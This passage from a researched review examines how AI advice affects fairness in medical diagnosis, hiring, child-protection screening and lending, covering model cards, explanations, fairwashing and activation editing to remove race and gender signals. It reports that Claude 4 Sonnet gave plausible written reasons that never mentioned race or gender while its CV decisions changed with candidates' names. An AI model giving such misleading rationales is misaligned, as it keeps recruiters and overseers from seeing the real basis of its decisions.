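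Matthew Groh, who led the study, says in Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* that "it's not the AI that is biased, it's how physicians use it". With the AI's advice, primary-care physicians became more accurate on both light and dark skin, but they improved more on light skin. The advice therefore widened the gap without making diagnosis less accurate for patients with dark skin. No test of the classifier alone could have predicted this, so the result strongly supports the view that fairness depends on the whole decision process. A clinic that withdrew the tool would restore the smaller gap but make more mistakes with both groups.

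The evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of doctor depends on how their diagnoses were scored. The contrast was statistically significant when a case counted as correct if any diagnosis on the doctor's final list was right. When only the first choice counted, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of responses. They were misled more often when all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong. In those cases, dermatologists made the suggestion their first choice 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14%. Groh thinks specialists weigh a suggestion against their broad knowledge, while generalists accept it when it fits a pattern they know. If generalists know fewer patterns on dark skin, they would more often pass over correct suggestions for dark-skinned patients.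 The experiment did not test this explanation.

The order of the buttons also affected doctors' decisions. When the button for making the classifier's suggestion the first choice came last instead of first, doctors pressed it nine percentage points less often. The accuracy of their first choices was 12 points lower among dermatologists and seven points lower among primary-care physicians. A developer could test the classifier thoroughly without testing the effect of button order.

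The doctors had one photograph per case and could not question or examine a patient, so the results apply best to clinics that diagnose from pictures sent online. The experiment also leaves out some of the ways a clinic catches errors, such as referrals. Before seeing any advice, primary-care physicians said they would refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist 4.4 percentage points more often than patients with light skin. In a real clinic, some of those referrals would presumably correct a wrong diagnosis.

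### Recruiters with a biased adviser

Groh's doctors received fair advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what people do with advice that favours one race. They recruited 528 people in the United States online to act as CV screeners for one of 16 occupations. Each participant saw a job description and five male candidates, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were designed to be about equally qualified, while the fifth was clearly unsuitable and included to check attention. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Anyone who rejected the unsuitable candidate therefore had to pick either two white candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

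Each participant made a first choice without advice, then three more with it. The researchers invented the recommendations. For the "moderate" bias, they copied or reversed the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking similar CVs. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
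|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. Neither hiring experience nor participants' own beliefs about race and status made a detectable difference. Participants who rated the advice as poor still followed it to some extent. When the software recommended no white candidates for a high-status job, they became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

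The design probably exaggerates how readily people follow AI advice. The four main candidates were about equally good, so the recommendation was almost the only thing that separated them, and following it did the imaginary employer no harm. A recruiter advised to choose a weak candidate over a strong one would have a reason to disagree. The participants also had no connection to the employer and faced no consequences for a bad choice. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can determine close decisions, which are common in hiring, but not that it would lead a recruiter to reject a clearly better applicant.

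Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, before screening the CVs. These participants' choices followed racial stereotypes less, with a shift of about 13% towards Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The researchers also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which people relied less on biased hiring advice once they noticed the bias. Noticing bias is harder in practice, because a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time has little chance of seeing a pattern.

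### A risk score in a Colorado county

The best evidence that people can use an imperfect model well comes from child protection. Agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year reporting possible child abuse or neglect, and staff have minutes to decide which families to investigate. A child can die if staff miss the danger, and an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family.

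In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to the agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss the new reports. For a random set of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, so the trial compared families whose scores were always available to the teams with families whose scores never were.

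The model mainly used the family's past dealings with child protection. It did not use race or any information about the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records that were not used to build the model. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index. Children whose social workers had access to the model's score were 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index and had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The first result is only just statistically significant, and the second narrowly misses significance. The number of investigations did not change, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

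The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for other children. The score appeared to shrink these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after finding that their statistical software had made an error in the calculation.

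They also compared how often the teams investigated different groups. When teams could not see the score, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When teams could see it, the two rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial, about 4%, were Black, and dividing them by risk and by access to the score left about 23 in the smallest group. Siblings share one decision, so a few families could have accounted for much of the difference. Across all Black children, the score reduced investigations by an estimated 13 points, which is also imprecise. The trial gives some reason to hope that a score can reduce excessive investigation of Black families, but the size of any reduction is very uncertain.

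The team was also not entirely independent of the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial, although neither is an author of the paper.

### How the social workers used the score

At each level of the score, the teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they could see the score. Seeing it changed which children they chose within each level, so they weren't simply investigating those with the highest scores. Among families the teams did not investigate, children later suffered less harm if the team had seen the score. Among families they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% of cases when the team had seen the score and 6% when it had not. The investigators did not normally know the score, so they probably didn't find more injuries just by looking harder.

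Notes from the meetings suggest an explanation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history. The shifts were small, about four percentage points each, and the notes varied a lot in quality. But the explanation fits the finding that nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty expressed in the notes.

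The researchers calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, without using staff judgment. Gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income would all have been larger than when staff used the score, though some of the estimates are imprecise. Hispanic and low-income children would have faced significantly more investigations than when staff worked without a score. Even under several assumptions that favored the automatic rule, it did no better for children's health than staff using the score. The county could not legally have used such a rule, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even when the family has no history.

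The model learned from past removals, which may reflect bias, and its rankings by themselves would have spread investigations less evenly. People using it seem to have made better decisions than either they or the model would have made alone.

### Two trials in Pennsylvania and beyond

A second randomised trial reached a similar conclusion about safety. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' case records included a risk score. Children with the highest scores then received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for children with lower scores. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

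Staff in Northampton shifted their attention towards the high scores, which the Colorado teams had not done. The later outcomes differ too. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in repeat reports, but they consider repeat reports a poor measure of harm because these depend on who is watching a family. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. That is reassuring for an agency worried about serious harm from such a tool, but it doesn't show that the score narrowed disparities, and a trial can miss a modest widening.

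The largest study of race comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. About half of the reports there involve a Black child, so the study has far more such reports than the one in Colorado. In August 2016 the county began to show call screeners a score from 1 to 20 for reports of neglect. If the score is above 17 and a child in the family is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

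*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 such reports from before and after the change. Before the change, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if a report involved a Black child, and afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. In the simplest version of the comparison, the investigation rate fell by about four points for Black children and barely changed for white children. The effect was strongest among the reports with the highest scores, where the default applied. A default gives staff less discretion to treat equal scores differently, and decisions did vary less between screeners after the tool was introduced.

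The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The researchers had a better comparison for this outcome, because state law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, whatever the score. If some other reform had reduced the racial gap in removals across the county, it should have affected these reports too. The result was similar with and without this comparison.

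The study was not a randomised trial, and it had no comparison group for the screening decision because abuse reports are investigated automatically. An unrelated change in how screeners treated Black families could therefore account for some of the narrower gap, although the racial gap showed no sign of closing before 2016. The overall result also depends on the method. The study's 2022 version, which used abuse reports as a comparison throughout, found no significant effect on the gap in investigations across all reports. It found a large reduction, of 9.6 points, only among reports that scored 19 or 20.

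Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also have a stake in the tool. They disclose in the 2022 version that the county had contracted them to build it and that they continue to work with the county. This is a good reason to want an independent team to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also argue that families of both races became better off. They count an investigation as a false positive if no removal followed, and a decision not to investigate as a false negative if the child was later removed. Both kinds of error fell for Black and white children. But officials and courts decide on removals, so any bias in those decisions can distort the measure, as bias in the managers' ratings could in the insurer's case. The Colorado trial's hospital records are a sounder test, though they cover far fewer Black children.

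### Recruiters who could ignore the list

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies real recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, the software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates. They can examine the list before searching, or skip it and search on their own.

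Across 58,765 jobs, the researchers compared the software's lists, lists from recruiters working alone, and lists from recruiters who combined the software's recommendations with their own searches. They measured fairness as the ratio of women's to men's selection rates among qualified candidates. Recruiters alone produced fairer lists than the software alone, and more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

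The platform hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they probably didn't balance the lists on purpose. They may have reached a more varied set of people just by combining two ways of searching. This would be similar to the ensembles in the previous section, where different models could offset each other's errors.

But the recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, often based on the vacancy's industry or how difficult it seemed. The study can't rule out that they tended to use the list for jobs where balanced shortlists are easier to find, which would make the combination look fair for reasons unrelated to the software. Gender was also unknown for about 23% of the CVs, and the researchers inferred it for another 36%. Jobindex doesn't learn whom its clients hire, so the results cover only candidates whom recruiters viewed, clicked on or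 contacted. One of the two researchers works at Jobindex.

Kaya and Bogers also cite a study in which people chose from lists that software had balanced for gender. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in professions where people had strong preferences. As in the courtroom example, the advice was equal, but people overrode it more often for one group than for the other.

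### What might explain the difference

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Effect on the gap | Information the model lacked | Who decided | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Widened by generalists | None, since both had only the image | One doctor | No |
| Simulated CV screening | Followed the advice | None beyond the CVs | One online participant | No |
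| Colorado | Possibly narrowed | The new allegation | A team of social workers | Yes |
| Northampton | No sign of widening | Unclear | A supervisor | Yes |
| Allegheny | Narrowed | The caller's account | A screener and sometimes a supervisor | Yes |
| Jobindex | Narrowest when recruiters used both | Little, since both had the CV and the job advertisement | One recruiter | Yes |

**Information** is the most convincing explanation. A person who knows something the model doesn't has a sound reason to depart from its advice, while someone who sees only the same photograph or CV often has just a hunch. The Colorado teams' notes support this, as does an episode in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a technical fault there that made the system display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and co-authors (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow those scores, presumably because they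 didn't fit what else the screeners knew about the family, a check that participants in the CV experiment didn't have.

This leads Grimon and Mills to suggest that it can help for designers to keep some information out of the model, so that staff know exactly what they must assess themselves. Including the new allegation in the score might have made the score more accurate but the workers less careful, though their trial did not compare the two designs.

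Extra information can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Danish recruiters had little of it. Kentucky's judges presumably knew things about each defendant that the score did not include, and their discretion still widened the gap. People may override advice because of private knowledge or prejudice, and the override looks the same in the records either way.

**Group discussion** might expose weak reasoning before a team decides. In Colorado, the fairness gains were larger on some measures for larger teams. But the county didn't randomly assign people to larger or smaller teams, and no one in the trial decided alone. Recruiters at Jobindex mostly worked alone, and the researchers excluded jobs that several of them shared. So discussion may help, but it doesn't seem necessary.

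The evidence on **time** is mixed. The CV experiment gave people four minutes for five candidates to reflect the time pressure on real recruiters, which may lead them to rely on simple rules. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in discussions of at least 15 minutes. But a long discussion is also a sign of a difficult case, so the trial doesn't show that spending longer on an easy case would help. Lack of time can also be a reason to have a score. In Allegheny, screeners had access to all the information behind the score but didn't always have time to read it.

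**Expertise** helped the dermatologists, but hiring experience made no difference in the CV experiment. The kind of expertise may matter more than the amount. Before they saw any advice, primary-care physicians who treated mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. A doctor needs to know how a disease looks on dark skin to judge a suggestion about it, but a recruiter learns little from years of hiring about whether a recommendation depends on race. Experienced staff can also become complacent. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

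The groups of studies in the table differ most clearly in whether participants were doing real work, but the court cases don't fit this pattern, because Kentucky's judges were also making real decisions. People might plausibly take more care at work. The Colorado staff had trained with examples that taught them not to rely on the score alone, and they knew that a mistake could lead to a child's death, whereas online participants have neither that training nor that responsibility.

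Experiments and field studies also answer different questions. Experimenters can test how people respond to a deliberately biased recommendation. A child-protection agency can't ethically do that, so the field studies only show what happened with particular tools, compared with what staff did before or without them. They are better evidence about whether an agency should adopt such a tool, but they provide little evidence about whether staff would resist a badly biased one. The CV experiment gives reason to doubt that they would, at least when the cases are close.

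In real work, software can also influence decisions in ways that an override rate doesn't measure. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters generally believed that they had the final say, but many used language models to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews, or summarise what a candidate had said. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best answer, the recruiter has no recommendation to override, and a log would show only a human decision.

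Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using these tools, because managers demanded it or because applicants were using AI themselves. Surati and colleagues saw signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills as a result. They did not measure whom the recruiters hired, and only a small fraction of the 560 people they approached took part, so the interviews can't show how common this is or whether it made hiring less fair. But if it is common, it undermines the most promising explanation for the good results in Colorado. The social workers there could improve on the score because they heard the allegation themselves, and a recruiter who reads only a model's summary of an interview lacks that advantage.

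## Do transparency and interpretability prevent unfair decisions?

Recruiters who see only a score or a summary might catch more of the software's mistakes if they knew how it worked. Developers can provide documentation about the model, explanations of individual decisions, and tools that inspect or change its internal workings. The table shows who must notice a problem, and what they must then do, for each of these to improve an outcome.

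| Safeguard | Who must notice what | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The insurer's buyer must see that the model works worse for people like its applicants, or that nobody tested it on them | Reject the product, limit its use or run further tests |
| Explanations | A recruiter must see that a score rests on a bad reason | Set the score aside and assess the applicant properly |
| Internal tools | An engineer with access to the model must find that race or sex affects its results | Edit the model, then check it in the setting where the insurer will use it |

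### What model cards contain

The usual document for making a model transparent is a model card, a fact sheet that the developer publishes with the model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of research on AI bias, reproduces the outline that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A card states who built the model and how, what it is for, and which uses are out of scope. It lists the groups and conditions that may affect performance, the measures and cut-offs the developer chose, and the test data. It also gives results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as Black women.

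The insurer would learn most from the out-of-scope uses and the results by group, but many developers leave these out. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a manual check of 500 model cards, in which 96% lacked details of bias, risks and limitations and 99% listed no out-of-scope uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, covered bias and fairness, but that count includes superficial mentions. Over 90% of the same cards described the model's architecture.

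Large developers have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of companies that build general-purpose models, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The index covers much more than fairness, so the drop doesn't show how much fairness disclosures declined.

A complete card can still mislead a buyer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research by Jiang and co-authors that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. Cards also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as CV screeners and found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap.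 If the insurer's vendor switches to a newer model, the card the insurer read at purchase may describe a bias that has since disappeared or reversed.

These studies measured what developers write but did not examine how deployers use it. According to the position paper on open-weight models, current model cards concentrate on how developers built a model and give too little help to the people who must evaluate and use it, so even a conscientious buyer may find no information to act on.

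### Do explanations help people reject unfair advice?

An explanation of a single decision usually shows which facts pushed the result up or down. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether such explanations help people correct stereotyped advice. They asked 600 people online to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong. The AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

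One group of participants saw no explanation. A second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models that had separate vocabularies but agreed on all 14 cases.

Neither explanation made people more accurate. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw the gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, but were no better at identifying the wrong recommendations. The gendered words still narrowed the differences between men's and women's error rates, while the job-related words widened them.

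Overriding an AI's advice almost at random can make its errors more equal between men and women. The AI recommended "teacher" for six of the seven women, but three of those six were professors. Suppose a participant suspects sexism and overrides two of the six recommendations at random. On average, this corrects one mistake and creates another, so accuracy stays the same. But the AI's original errors all labelled women professors as teachers or male teachers as professors. After the overrides, only two women professors are labelled as teachers, and one woman teacher is labelled as a professor, as three male teachers were.

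The job-related highlights are the more worrying result for an employer, because they gave people a respectable reason to trust recommendations that were just as stereotyped. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), an earlier review, found that explanations often failed to help people judge when to rely on AI and sometimes made their judgement worse.

Many models have no access to sex or race but discriminate through a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected trait. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared this with discrimination based directly on the trait. Its 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. In each round, the model predicted timely repayment for three of five men and two of five women. One version used gender directly,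 and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

Some participants saw a bar chart showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. After the first round, the researchers disclosed that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges women mostly attended.

| What participants received | Model used gender | Model used university |
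|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | More people noticed the bias, but they approved fewer women | People did not notice the bias, and they approved fewer women |
| Disclosure only | No clear change | People noticed the bias if they also learned about the colleges, but their decisions were no fairer |
| Disclosure added to explanation | People approved more women, but the gap did not narrow significantly | More people noticed the bias, and their decisions became fairer |

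Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it. This conflicts with Schoeffer's finding that visible gender bias led people to challenge predictions. The format of the explanations might account for the difference, though neither study tested this. Goyal's chart showed gender as one factor among several plausible ones, whereas all the highlighted words in Schoeffer's experiment came from a list chosen for its link to gender.

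Goyal's results suggest that the insurer should give recruiters the tool's overall record as well as a reason for each score. Recruiters who know that the software recommends fewer women, partly because it marks down career breaks, can look for that bias in its scores. But someone must first measure the gap in recommendations and identify career breaks as a proxy for gender.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried showing people a chart of an AI model's ethnic bias alongside its recommendations. The 48 non-expert participants decided whether to parole fictitious prisoners. The researchers gave the same criminal records to Black and white men and women, so no group had a worse record than another. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations and some with both recommendations and charts.

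Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. The recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups, may explain most of this improvement, because adding the charts improved fairness only marginally. The charts also came from a random number generator rather than a real model, so the experiment shows how people react to a warning about bias, but not whether an accurate warning helps them catch biased advice.

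### Explanations that hide the real reason

A company can also choose an explanation that conceals discrimination. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers one demographic group for no good reason. Suppose the bank denies a loan to a woman from another group. She would have received it if she had belonged to the preferred group, or if her income had been twice as high. The bank tells her only about the income. The explanation is true, but it gives her no reason to suspect discrimination and contest the decision.

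A company can make an unfair model look fair by publishing a simple set of rules that imitates the whole model's decisions but treats groups more equally. Researchers call this "fairwashing". *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for such rules.

Suppose the insurer's model selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 25 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.5. The vendor finds a rule based on experience and qualifications that selects 45 of those 50 from group A, and the same 25 plus 15 others from group B. The rule differs from the model on only 20 of the 200 applicants, so the vendor can advertise it as a 90% accurate account of how the model works. The vendor's rule has an impact ratio of 40 ÷ 45, or 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule.

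Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading rules can also fit decisions not used to build them, and even other models. Testing the rules on new applicants may therefore fail to expose them. The researchers propose measuring the risk by how widely measured unfairness varies among simple models that closely imitate the original. If some rules that match 90% of the model's decisions have an impact ratio of 0.5 and others that match as many have 0.89, an accurate explanation is weak evidence of the model's fairness. An investigator with records of applicants' groups can ignore the rules and count the model's actual decisions for each group.

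Language models can give misleading reasons without anyone intending it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet made a different decision when the candidate's name and pronouns were changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams", citing long experience and transferable skills, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

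A recruiter who read only one of the two answers would probably find it sensible. The emergency-department agents described earlier also gave plausible reasons that never mentioned race. Asking a model to justify its answer doesn't reliably make it fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on CVs without names and found that asking for a rationale sometimes amplified the bias.

### Realistic hiring instructions bring out bias

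Karvonen and Marks began with simple tests like those in earlier research. When a model received a CV, a short instruction and one of four warnings against discrimination, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers pages and the job's location.

When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CVs. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the instructions also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The models also favoured women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so those passages probably did not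 cause the bias.

Newer models may respond differently, but the experiment shows why a vendor's test with a generic instruction can give false reassurance. The insurer's description of itself could change the result, and the vendor may never see that description.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Instead of adding more warnings, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations. Their method relies on the finding that a language model often represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so that texts differing in that concept lie at different points along one line. The steps for race are:

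1. Run the model on invented cases, such as hiring and credit decisions, with signs of race that vary between cases. At each layer (a stage of the model's processing), average the activations separately for each race.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction that separates the groups. Rescale it so that numbers which naturally vary a lot don't dominate, then set its length to 1.
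3. Find each group's average position along this direction. The midpoint between the two positions is the neutral value.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move every activation along the direction to the neutral value. Do this at every layer and for every word or word fragment.

In symbols, with v for an activation, u for the direction and b for the midpoint:

new v = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

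Suppose texts with white names have an average position of 6 along the line and texts with Black names an average of 2, so the midpoint is 4. If the same point in two CVs has positions of 5.5 and 2.5, the edit moves both to 4. This removes the difference between them along the line and leaves information in unrelated directions unchanged. The researchers made the same correction for gender. They used the midpoint because setting the position to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

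The researchers tested the edit on four models whose weights anyone can download. In one, Mistral Small, adding Meta's details had raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points. With the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even under the realistic conditions. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, which would still be on a CV after names were removed. This is good evidence that the directions captured something general, since the researchers had found them using invented cases and then tested them on real CVs.

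The edit had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two. Under realistic conditions, the share of candidates accepted by Gemma-3 12B rose from 53.5% to 67%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that seems unlikely to explain all of Gemma's rise. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would add only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. After such an edit, an employer with a fixed number of interviews would need to adjust its cut-off and then measure the gap again.

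### Where editing has worked and failed

Other attempts have had mixed results. In an earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited a set of directions linked to race in a small Gemma model, reducing its racial bias by 57% in simulated university admissions and by 38% in hiring. An edit developed for admissions also worked for hiring.

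But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edited model accepted only about 4% of applicants, down from 41%. The bias score still improved, because a model that rejects nearly everyone treats all groups alike. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer, only at the end of the text, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer throughout the text, which may be why their later method worked better under new conditions.

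*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) found that corrections learned on one dataset reduced racial bias on another in most of the settings tested. *DSO* (2025) reports that a method for reducing gender bias, applied at full strength, lowered the accuracy of one model that handles both images and text by 16 percentage points on questions with a clear answer. At a fifth of that strength, accuracy held up and bias still fell somewhat.

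Deleting the direction that represents a trait inside a model doesn't always remove the model's bias. In tests of language models that make recommendations, *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) found signs that deleting a gender direction may redistribute a model's sensitivity to gender instead of ending it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing too little information about a trait can give a false sense of protection, and that this information may overlap with information the task needs. For example, an applicant's years of work at a women's refuge suggest her gender but may also be her most relevant experience.

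### Hidden signals behind fair decisions

A model can also treat racial groups equally while representing race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved about 27% of each group and made different decisions within only 22 pairs. Yet the difference between its activations for the two groups grew through almost all its layers.

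To see whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. The largest multiple turned nearly all the approvals into rejections when added in some middle layers. Shifting the activations for rejected applicants with Black names in the opposite direction rarely got them approved. In a different model, Qwen2.5, decisions on applicants with Black names were easier to change than decisions on applicants with white names.

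The researchers multiplied the signal by up to 40, which wouldn't happen when a model processes an ordinary mortgage application. Their experiment shows that the information could affect decisions, not that it normally does. But Karvonen and Marks found that the same Gemma model became biased in hiring when they added ordinary company details. A fair result with one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence that the model will ignore race when the instructions change.

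Reading a model's internals is not yet a reliable way to detect this risk. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people may be able to interpret, and found no feature that clearly represented race. Karvonen and Marks saw hints that such features could predict which models would become biased, but they had too few models to be confident. Attempts to predict which anti-bias warnings would fail gave inconsistent results.

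### What an edited model leaves to the deployer

If the edit works, two people with the same CV should get nearly the same recommendation whatever their names suggest about race or gender. The insurer could make the edit itself if it ran a downloadable model, but otherwise it would need the vendor to do it. It would still have to test the edited model with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks generally left out detailed job descriptions. They compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, so their results don't cover age or disability.

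Real applicants also differ in more than their names. In the 2026 study of corrections that carried over between datasets, the improvement came mainly from reducing the direct effect of race, not the effect of facts correlated with race. If women applying to the insurer have more career breaks than men, an edited model may still put them at a disadvantage by marking down every applicant with a break. The insurer has to decide whether a career break helps predict how well someone would handle claims.

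## How organisations' choices change the effect of a safeguard

Several choices can change what a safeguard achieves, including whether to hold career breaks against an applicant, what the model should predict, how high a score must be, how staff should act on the scores, which results to monitor and when to stop using the system. The deployer makes most of these choices, though the developer has sometimes already made them.

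### Predicting cost instead of illness

Mullainathan's example of a fixable bias came from an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It went wrong because it predicted the cost of each patient's care rather than the patient's needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

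Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of its white patients and $1,500 on each chronic illness of its Black patients. A white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000, so a model that predicts spending gives them the same score. The score is accurate for both, and it would pass a calibration test against spending. But if extra help starts at $7,000, a white patient with four illnesses qualifies and a Black patient with four does not.

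Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly credit this whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different targets, which is a better guide to the effect of changing the target. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

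The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it found that training the model to predict a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the gap in illness between Black patients and other patients with the same score. That result came from stored records, so it doesn't show who received help afterwards.

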